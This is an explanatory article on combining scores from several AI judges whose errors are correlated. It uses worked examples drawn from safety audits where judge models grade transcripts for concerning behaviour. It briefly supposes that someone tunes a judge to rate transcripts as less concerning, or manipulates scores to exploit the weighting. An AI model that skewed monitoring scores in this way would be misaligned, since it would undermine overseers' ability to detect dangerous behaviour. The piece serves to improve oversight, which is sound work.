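# Combining AI judges whose errors are correlated: when a second judge makes the conclusion less accurate

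## What a second judge is meant to add

An AI judge is a language model that scores another AI system's output or gives a verdict on it. Developers and outside evaluators use AI judges where human reading would take too long or cost too much, for instance to mark free-form answers or to search thousands of test conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour. The overseer is the person or procedure that combines the judges' outputs into one conclusion. Many overseers use two or more judges to make the conclusion more accurate, and this often works. But a second judge adds less when it makes mistakes on the same items as the first, and some common ways of combining their scores then make the conclusion less accurate than the better judge's alone.

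Safety auditing gives a concrete example. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, uses three models (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). An auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the software tools in it, a target model (the one under test) responds, and a judge model grades the transcript for the behaviour of interest. Suppose an overseer has one judge that rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how concerning the target's behaviour was, and is thinking of adding a second judge from another company. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, scored their Petri transcripts with two such judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the plain average. They followed a practice they found in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The practice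 dates back to at least 2024, when *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) used the mean of the scores from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o as the safety score on four of its five benchmarks.

### Where panels came from

In early 2024 most researchers who used an AI judge used a single large one, typically GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed using a "panel of LLM evaluators" instead, in which several smaller models from different families score the same output separately and their results are pooled. Their own panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took a vote when the judges marked an output correct or incorrect, and an average when the judges scored it from 1 to 5.

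Verga and colleagues argued for a panel mainly as a way to reduce error. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so drawing the panel from separate families reduces the effect of each judge's bias. Verga and colleagues also pointed to human annotation, where pooling several people's judgements reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Cost was another reason, since the three small models together cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

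People add a second judge in the hope that separate errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this hope to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and, crucially, that all vote independently.

### The score model

To say how much a second judge adds, one needs a model of what a score consists of. A simple one will do:

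score = true value + bias + noise

The true value is the score the transcript deserves. A judge's error is its score minus the true value. In the model, this error is the sum of bias, which is the same on every item, and noise, which varies from item to item and averages to zero.

Here are eight invented transcripts, with higher scores meaning more concerning behaviour.

| Transcript | True value | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score | Judge 1's error | Judge 2's error |
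|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 | +1 | +3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | +1 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Each judge's errors sum to zero, so neither judge is biased (b1 = b2 = 0). The variance of a judge's noise is therefore the average of its squared errors, which is 1 for judge 1 and 32/8 = 4 for judge 2. The error spread is the square root of the variance, so s1 = 1 and s2 = 2.

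Mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, includes both bias and noise. Each error is the bias b plus noise with variance s², so squaring the errors and averaging over items gives b² + s². The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the two judges' scores vary together after subtracting the true value. Multiplying the two errors on each transcript and averaging the products gives (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/8 = 1.5. Dividing by the product of the two spreads, 1 × 2, gives ρ = 0.75. ρ ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the errors have no linear relation.

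| Quantity | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 1 if it scored every transcript half a point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (b) | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Error spread (s) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance (s²) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean squared error (b² + s²) | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Error correlation with the other judge (ρ) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column shows that ρ does not measure bias. Two judges could both score every transcript two points too low and still have an error correlation of zero.

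The running example from here on uses these values (s1 = 1, s2 = 2, ρ = 0.75 and no bias). The correlation is fairly high but plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which also defines error as the model's rating minus the human one, found a correlation of about 0.65 between models rating résumés. Judge 2 scores D, G and H exactly right, while judge 1 misses each by a point, so an overseer might reasonably expect judge 2 to contribute something.

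Noise in this sense covers two things. One is randomness, since a judge that reads the same text twice may score it differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same answers 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to the repetition alone, a spread of about 0.6 points. An overseer can reduce this part by running the same judge several times and averaging the scores. The other is a misreading of a particular transcript that recurs on every run, such as taking a sarcastic threat for a real one. Rerunning the judge does not reduce this error, which is the part of the noise that another judge may share.

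Bias is even harder to reduce. Scoring more tasks reduces the noise in an evaluation's result but not a judge's systematic distortion (*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, 2026). *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses a score model close to the one above, with a fixed offset for each judge plus residual noise, but it measures the offset from the panel's own mean, so a bias that the whole panel shares doesn't show up. That shared bias is the most important one to know about in safety work, so here bias means distance from the true value.

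Averaging in a second judge is meant to reduce noise and cancel bias. Take two unbiased judges, each with an error spread of 1. If their noise is independent, then when one scores too high, the other is as likely to score too low as too high, and their average has a variance of 0.5, half that of either judge alone. If their noise has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.75 the variance is 0.875, a much smaller gain, and at ρ = 1 the second judge adds nothing. Biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Opus 5 scored 0.15 points below human labels on average and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.72 points below, so the average of the two was 0.44 points too low.

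### Agreement and shared error

Agreement between two judges doesn't measure how reliable they are or how much error they share, because they can agree when both are right or when both are wrong in the same way. An overseer usually sees the scores but not the true values, and so can't tell from agreement alone which is the case.

In the eight transcripts, the judges' scores correlate at 0.83, partly because their errors correlate at 0.75. Suppose instead that the errors were independent, with the same spreads of 1 and 2, and that the judges used a wider scale on which the true values had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1.5. Their scores would then correlate at 0.87. Agreement would be slightly higher without any shared error, because the transcripts would differ more from one another and both judges would detect those differences.

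The same thing happens with right-or-wrong verdicts. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) calculate the agreement expected by chance between two independent models as the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two that are each 50% accurate will agree on half. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even when the models make errors independently, so Goel and colleagues subtract the chance level before calling two models similar.

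Real panels can instead agree closely on a wrong answer. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% expected for independent judges of the same quality. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar result on a much smaller set, where four models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, all failed the same six of 46 hard science questions. Agreement can also hide a shared bias. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judges from three companies agreed so closely that taking their median had no clear advantage over taking their mean, but the jury was consistently stricter than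 panels of medical experts.

Human labels are the obvious remedy, but the judges can influence them. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked their judges against one author's ratings of 65 transcripts. The rater did not know which judge had given which verdict, but read all the verdicts and justifications while rating. If every judge made the same mistake and argued for it well, the rater could have repeated it in the "true" value.

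Models from competing companies make some of the same errors partly because they learn from overlapping training data and may pick up the same preferences from it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, list verbosity, stylistic preferences and training artefacts among the hidden influences on judges' scores, and warn that plain averaging can amplify the resulting mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 across families. Kim and colleagues found more shared error between models of the same developer or architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. An overseer who simply picks the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair that shares more errors.

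The rubric is another source of correlated error, since overseers tend to give every judge the same one. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had a judge score about forty qualities in a single call instead of one per call, the bias of two companies' models shifted in the same direction. Opus 5's went from −0.15 to −1.02, and that of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, went from −1.94 to −2.80. Some items are also hard for every judge. Several of the target models in that study showed little or none of their reasoning, so any judge looking there for signs that the target suspected a test had less evidence to use.

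### Less accurate than what?

How much a panel appears to help depends heavily on which single judge it is compared with. Verga and colleagues scored judges by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human raters beyond chance. On three sets of questions, their panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, clearly better than GPT-4, the judge they wanted to replace, which scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel's best member on each set scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was barely ahead on the first two sets and behind Claude 3 Haiku alone on the third.

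Here, a combination of judges is "less accurate" if its mean squared error is higher than that of the better judge alone. This is the comparison that matters to an overseer who already has the better judge and is deciding whether to add another. In the running example, judge 1 alone has an error of 1 and judge 2 alone has an error of 4. Most combinations improve on judge 2, but any with an error above 1 is less accurate than judge 1 alone.

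One objection to this demanding standard is that it assumes the overseer knows which judge is better. Verga and colleagues found no single best judge across all their settings, while the panel did well throughout, so a panel is a safer choice for an overseer who cannot tell. Even with labels, it can be unclear which judge is better. On the 65 transcripts, Opus 5 tracked the human ratings more closely (a rank correlation of 0.815, against 0.701 for GPT-5.6 Sol) and had the smaller bias, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller average miss (1.52 points, against 1.60). Their average had the smallest miss, 1.45 points, with a rank correlation of 0.799. A second judge can also provide a score when the first refuses to score a transcript, which is a good reason to have one even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Still, an overseer who can get some labelled transcripts can usually form a view about which judge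 is more precise, and ignoring that view sacrifices accuracy.

A panel can be more or less accurate than its best member. In one of Kohli's three datasets, the majority vote of nine judges was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every one of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes by the paper's estimate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Whether a panel beats its best member therefore depends on the judges' weights and relative precision as well as on how much their errors overlap.

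An overseer considering a second judge has two separate questions to answer. The first is whether adding it raises the total error, which can happen even with honest judges, and neither judge in the running example is biased. The second is whether a bias in judge 2 would move the combined score in the same direction as the bias. Suppose someone tunes judge 2 to rate every transcript half a point less concerning than it otherwise would. If judge 2 has a positive weight, the combined score drops a little. If its weight is negative, the combined score rises, and the tampering makes the target look worse. The formula for the best weights sometimes gives judge 2 a negative weight, in which case a bias can push the conclusion the opposite way even while the combination remains more accurate than judge 1 alone.

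## The best weights for two judges with correlated errors

Suppose neither judge is biased and the overseer combines their scores as a weighted sum:

combined score = w1 × judge 1's score + w2 × judge 2's score

The weights should sum to one. If they summed to 0.9, a transcript that both judges correctly scored at 8 would get a combined score of 7.2. When they sum to one, the combined score is the true value plus an error equal to w1 times judge 1's error plus w2 times judge 2's. That error averages to zero, so the overseer only has to minimise its variance. The overseer also has only one weight to choose, because w1 = 1 − w2.

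### Deriving the weight

Write w for the weight on judge 2. The variance of the combined score is

V(w) = (1 − w)²s1² + w²s2² + 2w(1 − w)ρs1s2

The first two terms come from each judge's own noise. The third comes from the noise they share, and the quantity ρs1s2 in it is the covariance of the errors, which is 1.5 in the running example. As w changes, V traces a parabola, so the minimum lies where the slope is zero:

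−2(1 − w)s1² + 2ws2² + 2(1 − 2w)ρs1s2 = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives w(s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2) = s1² − ρs1s2, and therefore

w2 = (s1² − ρs1s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2)

The denominator, D, is the variance of the difference between the two judges' errors. Because it is a variance, D is positive unless the judges always make identical errors, in which case every choice of weights gives the same score. When D is positive, the parabola opens upwards and this point is a minimum. Putting w2 back into V gives the lowest variance the overseer can reach, s1²s2²(1 − ρ²)/D.

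In the running example the numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and D is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. Judge 2's weight is therefore −0.25 and judge 1's is 1.25. The variance of the combined score is 4 × (1 − 0.5625)/2 = 0.875, against 1.00 for judge 1 alone. (Two equally precise judges averaged at this correlation also reach 0.875, but that is a coincidence.)

Bates and Granger published the formula in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts*, for two forecasts of the same quantity. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea back to Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but judged it unusable unless the distribution of the errors was known. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, took a Bayesian approach, asking what someone should believe after hearing several sources whose errors are related. If the errors follow a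 normal distribution and the overseer has no prior view of the true value, this approach gives the same weighted score.

A second source helped much more in Bates and Granger's own example than it does in the running example. As *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces it, two sets of monthly forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had a mean squared error of 150. If neither set was biased, these numbers imply an error correlation of about 0.56. The formula then gives weights of about 0.48 and 0.52, so the plain average was already almost the best combination, because the two forecasts were about equally precise. In the running example, judge 2's error spread is twice judge 1's, so the best weights are far from equal.

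### Why the noisier judge can get a negative weight

D is positive, so w2 has the same sign as its numerator, s1² − ρs1s2. This is negative when ρ > s1/s2, which is 0.5 in the running example. Judge 1's weight exceeds judge 2's by (s2² − s1²)/D, so it never falls below one half, and only the noisier judge can have a negative weight.

The overseer can see the gap between the two judges' scores but not judge 1's error. Both scores contain the same true value, so the gap is the difference between the judges' errors. Finding the best weights amounts to predicting judge 1's error from the gap and subtracting that prediction from judge 1's score.

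In the eight transcripts, judge 1 is one point too high on A, B, C and D, and judge 2 is too high on the same four by an average of 1.5 points. On the other four, judge 1 is one point too low and judge 2 is too low by an average of 1.5. Judge 2 tends to make the same mistake as judge 1, only larger. So if judge 2's score is above judge 1's, both are probably too high, and the overseer should move down from judge 1's score, away from judge 2's. The size of the correction is a quarter of the gap:

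combined score = judge 1's score − 0.25 × (judge 2's score − judge 1's score)

This is the same as weights of 1.25 and −0.25. Applied to the eight transcripts, it gives the following scores.

| Transcript | True value | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score | Combined score | Judge 1's error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.75 | +1 | +0.75 |
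| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6.25 | +1 | +1.25 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5.75 | −1 | −1.25 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | −1 | −1.25 |

The squared errors in the last column sum to 7, and 7/8 = 0.875. Judge 1's sum to 8.

Except on C, where the judges agree, the combined score lies outside the range of the two judges' scores. On A, the judges give 5 and 7, and the combined score is 4.5. An average with positive weights can't fall outside that range, but the overseer needs a score that does when both judges are too high or both are too low. On H, the combined score falls below 1, the lowest rating on the scale. The overseer can safely raise it to 1, since the true value can't be lower.

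The correction makes the estimates worse for D, G and H, the three transcripts that judge 2 scored exactly right. The gap between the scores on these transcripts came only from judge 1's mistake, so the overseer moved the estimate further in the wrong direction. The larger improvements on A, B, E and F more than make up for this, but the correction helps only on average.

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) uses the extreme case of ρ = 1 to explain the negative weight. If judge 2's error is always exactly twice judge 1's, then doubling judge 1's score and subtracting judge 2's, which means weights of 2 and −1, removes the error entirely. Two judges that always err together then give a more accurate result than two independent ones, provided that one errs by more and the overseer knows by how much. The weights become extreme if the spreads are nearly equal. With spreads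 of 1 and 1.01 and ρ = 1, the weights are 101 and −100, and a tiny mistake about either spread would ruin the result.

Clemen notes that Bates and Granger themselves argued that negative weights were anomalous, and Radchenko and colleagues describe setting them to zero as the usual practice in forecasting. An overseer also has reason to hesitate. Suppose judge 1 rates a transcript 4 for concerning behaviour and judge 2 rates it 9. The best weights give 2.75, so judge 2's high score has made the transcript look safer. If judge 2 noticed something real that judge 1 missed, the score should have gone up instead. In the past, a higher score from judge 2 usually meant that both judges were overreacting, and the formula is right only to the extent that this holds for this transcript too. Setting judge 2's weight to zero avoids the problem, but it leaves the overseer with judge 1 alone and gives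 up the whole gain from combining the two.

### Why the second judge never hurts at the best weights

The lowest variance over all weights can't be higher than judge 1's, because the overseer could always give judge 2 a weight of zero, which reproduces judge 1's score. Dickinson (1975), in *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts*, proved more generally that the best combination of any number of forecasts has an error variance no greater than that of any forecast in it.

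For two judges one can also calculate the size of the gain. Multiplying out V(w) gives

V(w) = s1² − 2w(s1² − ρs1s2) + w²D

By the formula for w2, the bracket equals w2D. Substituting and completing the square gives

V(w) = s1² − w2²D + (w − w2)²D

At the best weight, the last term is zero and the variance is s1² − w2²D. The gain over judge 1 alone is therefore w2²D, the squared weight on judge 2 times the variance of the judges' difference. The gain can't be negative. In the running example, the gain is 0.0625 × 2 = 0.125.

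The last term is the penalty for using a weight w other than w2. The penalty equals the gain when w is 0 or 2 × w2, so judge 2 helps only if its weight is between those values. In the running example that range is −0.5 to 0, so any positive weight on judge 2, including the 0.5 of a plain average, makes the conclusion less accurate than judge 1's score alone.

The gain is zero only when w2 is zero, which happens exactly when ρ = s1/s2. Radchenko and colleagues describe such a pair as one in which the noisier source equals the better one plus independent noise. For example, judge 2 might copy judge 1's score and then alter it at random. The gap between the scores would then be only the random alteration, which carries no information about judge 1's error.

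With s1 = 1 and s2 = 2, the best weights and the resulting variance change with the correlation as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | Weight on judge 1 | Weight on judge 2 | Variance of combined score | Weights on judge 2 that beat judge 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.875 | −0.50 to 0 |
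| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 | −1.14 to 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 to 0 |

As the correlation rises from zero, judge 2's value falls, reaches zero at 0.5 and then grows again. Above 0.8, judge 2 is more useful than an independent judge with the same spread. Below 0.5, it provides partly separate evidence about the transcript, and a modest positive weight is enough to use it. Above 0.5, it helps estimate judge 1's error, but the overseer has to know the correlation well and be willing to give judge 2 a negative weight. An overseer who allows only weights between 0 and 1 gains nothing from judge 2 at any correlation of 0.5 or more.

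### What the guarantee assumes

The result is a case of a general principle of decision theory, that free information can't hurt, on average, a Bayesian whose probabilities are correct. If someone looks at a new piece of evidence before making a decision, then whatever the evidence shows, the best decision given that evidence is at least as good, by that person's own probabilities, as the one they would have made without looking. Averaging over everything the evidence might show, they therefore expect to do at least as well by looking. If their probabilities are also correct, they will do at least as well on average, though any particular piece of evidence may still mislead them, as judge 2's scores do on D, G and H.

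For the two judges the principle needs several conditions.

- Neither judge is biased, or the overseer knows the biases and subtracts them. A hidden bias in judge 2 enters the combined score multiplied by w2, and V leaves it out.
- The overseer knows s1, s2 and ρ. The weights can be sensitive to small mistakes, and Winkler found the Bayesian version "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". In the running example a weight of −0.25 improves on judge 1 only if the true correlation is above 0.65. At a true correlation of 0.5 it would raise the variance to 1.19. With weights estimated from past data, one of the combined forecasts in Clemen and Winkler (1986), *Combining Economic Forecasts*, came out at −9.0 when all four individual forecasts lay between 3.3 and 8.5.
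- Those values hold for the transcripts the overseer is scoring now. A correlation measured on ordinary conversations might not apply to ones in which the target model is hiding something.
- Mean squared error is what the overseer cares about. For someone who only wants to know whether a score is above a threshold, a lower variance usually means fewer mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that.
- The second score costs nothing and changes nothing else. Judge 1 must score the transcript as it would have done alone, and nobody may adjust judge 2's scores to exploit the weights.

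The formula gives the best weighted sum even if the errors are not normally distributed, and the proof is the same. But without normality, a weighted sum may not be the best possible use of the scores, because the ideal correction need not be proportional to the gap between the judges. In the eight transcripts, judge 2 scores B, G and H one point higher than judge 1 does, and judge 1 is too high on only one of the three. A separate correction for each size of gap would do better there than always correcting by a quarter of the gap, though with only eight transcripts it would mostly fit chance errors.

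An overseer who knows something about the true values in advance can improve on weights that sum to one. If nearly all transcripts deserve a 1 or a 2, a combined score of 8 is more likely to be too high than too low, so it makes sense to lower it somewhat.

### More than two judges

With k judges, the overseer needs the variance of every judge's error and the covariance of every pair. These fill a k × k table, the covariance matrix Σ. The best weights are

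w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of k ones. In words: invert the matrix, add up each row, and divide the row sums by their total. The lowest variance is one divided by that total. For the running example Σ has rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). The row sums of its inverse are 2.5/1.75 and −0.5/1.75, with a total of 2/1.75, which again gives weights of 1.25 and −0.25 and a variance of 0.875.

Radchenko and colleagues work through a case with three forecasts whose error variances are 1, 3 and 5, where every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, and the formula gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.46, less than half that of the best forecast alone. As with two judges, the noisier forecasts help correct the most precise one.

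That route is closed when the judges are equally precise. Suppose all k judges have error spread s and every pair has correlation ρ. No judge stands out, so the best weights are all 1/k, and the best combination is the plain average. Its variance is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances divided by k², which simplifies to

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρs², however many judges the overseer adds. Adding a second judge achieves half of the reduction that an unlimited panel could achieve, whatever the correlation, and adding a third brings the total to two thirds.

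The effective number of judges expresses the same result as a head count. An average of n independent judges has a variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

with a ceiling of 1/ρ for an unlimited panel.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 judges | 5 judges | 12 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 | none |
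| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, developed this way of counting for experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes their method as finding how many independent experts would leave the same error variance as a group of equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each further source to someone making a decision can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited supply of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the truth. Clemen and Guerard later extended the method to forecasts of gross national product. By Clemen's account, one econometric forecast was worth obtaining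 for the current quarter, but a second did not appear worth paying for.

Researchers now apply the formula to AI judges. *SynthAVE* used it to estimate about 2.6 independent votes from a mean error correlation of 0.36. The ceiling at that correlation is 2.8, so hundreds more judge configurations of the same kind would add almost nothing. The paper concludes that a new prompt for an existing model adds little compared with a model from a new family. *RoPoLL* (2026) applied the ceiling to a pool of 13 judges and got about 2.0 on two datasets and 1.4 on a third. It also found diminishing returns from about the third judge onwards. However, its correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 appear to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors. Real differences between the items raise score correlations, so these ceilings may be too low.

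The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable. Radchenko and colleagues' three forecasts, with a correlation of 0.9, would have an effective number of 1.07 if they were equally precise. But their variances are unequal, and with the best weights they are as precise as about 2.2 independent copies of the best forecast. An effective number calculated from the average correlation alone describes a plain average of similar judges, so it can understate the precision a well-informed overseer could get from a mixed panel.

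The formula also treats error that changes from run to run differently from error that recurs. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) assumes that occasion noise, which changes from run to run, is independent between evaluators, but that their lasting preferences may be correlated. If twelve evaluators' preferences have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces the effect of those preferences only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent evaluators would. It still cuts the spread of their occasion noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased.

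Arbuzov applies this to a leaderboard on which a jury of AI judges scores 20 equally good models. The winner tends to be the model whose score has the largest upward error. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by an average of 2.09 on a log-odds scale. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their tastes are uncorrelated, but only to 1.07 if the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, no number of judges could reduce it below 0.89. Arbuzov chose the parameters behind these figures for illustration and didn't estimate any of the paper's bias parameters from a real panel.

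The floor in this example is the variance of the judges' preferences multiplied by their correlation, so a low correlation alone doesn't make a jury good. Ten judges with a preference spread of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 have a floor of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, measured as a variance. A more varied jury with a spread of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4 has a slightly worse floor of 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256. Judges from another model family lower the floor only if their own preferences aren't much stronger.

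## What equal weights and assumed independence do

An overseer who doesn't know the error correlation can't work out the best weights, but can use one of two simpler rules. The first takes the plain average of the scores, which requires no knowledge of the judges. The second gives the more precise judge more weight but treats the errors as independent, which requires only the two error spreads. Both rules always give judge 2 a positive weight, and in the running example any positive weight makes the conclusion less accurate. The same rules can help with other pairs of judges, depending on the error correlation and on the ratio r = s2/s1, which measures how much noisier judge 2 is.

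### Equal weights

Suppose again that neither judge is biased. Putting w = 0.5 into the formula for the variance of the combined score gives

V = (s1² + s2² + 2ρs1s2) / 4

The average is less accurate than judge 1 when this exceeds s1². Multiplying by 4 and dividing by s1² turns the condition into r² + 2ρr − 3 > 0, and solving the quadratic for r gives

s2/s1 > √(ρ² + 3) − ρ

If the errors are independent, the threshold is √3, or about 1.73, so judge 2 can improve the average even if its error spread is 70% larger than judge 1's. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.30. At 0.75 it is 1.14, so a judge 2 with an error spread 15% larger than judge 1's makes the average less accurate than judge 1 alone.

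In the running example r is 2 and the variance of the average is (1 + 4 + 3)/4 = 2.00, twice judge 1's. On the eight transcripts, the average is two points off on A, E and F, where judge 2 missed by three and judge 1 by one in the same direction. These three account for 12 of the total squared error of 16. The average halves judge 1's error on D, G and H, but this reduces the squared error by far less than A, E and F increase it.

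Correlation is only part of the reason the plain average is less accurate than judge 1 alone. Even with independent errors, the average would have a variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for judge 1. An overseer who knows that judge 2's spread is twice judge 1's can therefore reject the plain average without knowing the correlation, unless they have reason to think the correlation is well below zero.

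### Weights by precision, ignoring the correlation

Setting ρ to zero in the formula for the best weights gives judge 2 a weight of s1²/(s1² + s2²), or 1/(1 + r²), and judge 1 the rest. Each judge's weight is then proportional to one over its variance. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring the covariances in this way. With s1 = 1, the variance of the combined score is

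r²/(1 + r²) + 2ρr³/(1 + r²)²

The first term is what the variance would be if the errors were independent, and it is always below 1. The second comes from the correlation. The total exceeds 1, judge 1's own variance, when the second term is larger than 1/(1 + r²), which simplifies to

ρ > (1 + r²) / (2r³)

At r = 2 the threshold is 5/16, or about 0.31. The rule gives the judges in the running example weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The overseer believes the variance is 0.80, but the correlation adds 0.48, so the true variance is 1.28.

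At r = 2, judge 2's best weight is positive until the correlation reaches 0.5. But when the correlation is between 0.31 and 0.5, the rule gives judge 2 more than twice its best weight, which makes the combined result less accurate than judge 1 alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the same mistake in a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent of their own information. In the model, the person and the AI system draw on a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, even weak advice improves the person's decisions. If it is above one half, the advice makes those decisions worse unless the AI system is accurate enough. For a person with no prior view of the true value, the condition for advice to help reduces to the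 threshold above, with ρs2/s1 as the overlap.

Amin and colleagues also split the effect of the advice into the gain an ideal user would get from it and a penalty for using it badly. In the running example, the ideal gain is 0.125 and the penalty is 0.405, so the overseer ends up 0.28 worse off. The overlap in that example would be 1.5, but a share can't exceed 1. No source in their pool of evidence ever deserves a negative weight, so the pool leaves out the cases where assuming independence gets even the sign of judge 2's weight wrong, though the arithmetic still holds in those cases.

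The thresholds for both rules fall quickly as judge 2 gets noisier.

| Judge 2's error spread relative to judge 1's (r) | Plain average is worse than judge 1 when ρ is above | Independence weights are worse than judge 1 when ρ is above | Judge 2's best weight is negative when ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 2 | worse at any ρ from 0 up | 0.31 | 0.50 |
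| 3 | worse at any ρ | 0.19 | 0.33 |

When the correlation is positive and the overseer knows the spreads, the independence weights are never less accurate than the plain average, because they always lie between the best weights and equal ones. Their variance is also at most 46% above judge 1's, which happens when ρ = 1 and r is about 2.4, because a very noisy judge 2 gets almost no weight. The plain average has no such limit, since half of judge 2's error goes into the conclusion however large that error is.

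### Lower accuracy and unwarranted confidence

Assuming independence can make the conclusion less accurate, but much more often it makes the overseer too sure of it. The true variance exceeds the variance the overseer expects by 2w1w2ρs1s2, which is positive whenever both weights and the correlation are. Any positive correlation therefore makes the overseer overconfident, even one too small to make the combined score worse than judge 1's. For example, at r = 2 and ρ = 0.2, adding judge 2 lowers the variance from 1.00 to 0.93, but the overseer believes it has fallen to 0.80.

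An overseer who assumes independence can be overconfident even when the weights are the best possible. If the judges are equally precise, the overseer correctly weights them equally. But if the errors of each pair of judges have correlation ρ, the true variance of the average of k judges is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what the overseer expects, a ratio that grows as judges are added. With twelve judges, each with an error spread of 1, and a correlation of 0.75, the overseer expects the average to have an error spread of 0.29, but the actual spread is 0.88. The average is still slightly more accurate than any single judge, but much less accurate than the overseer believes.

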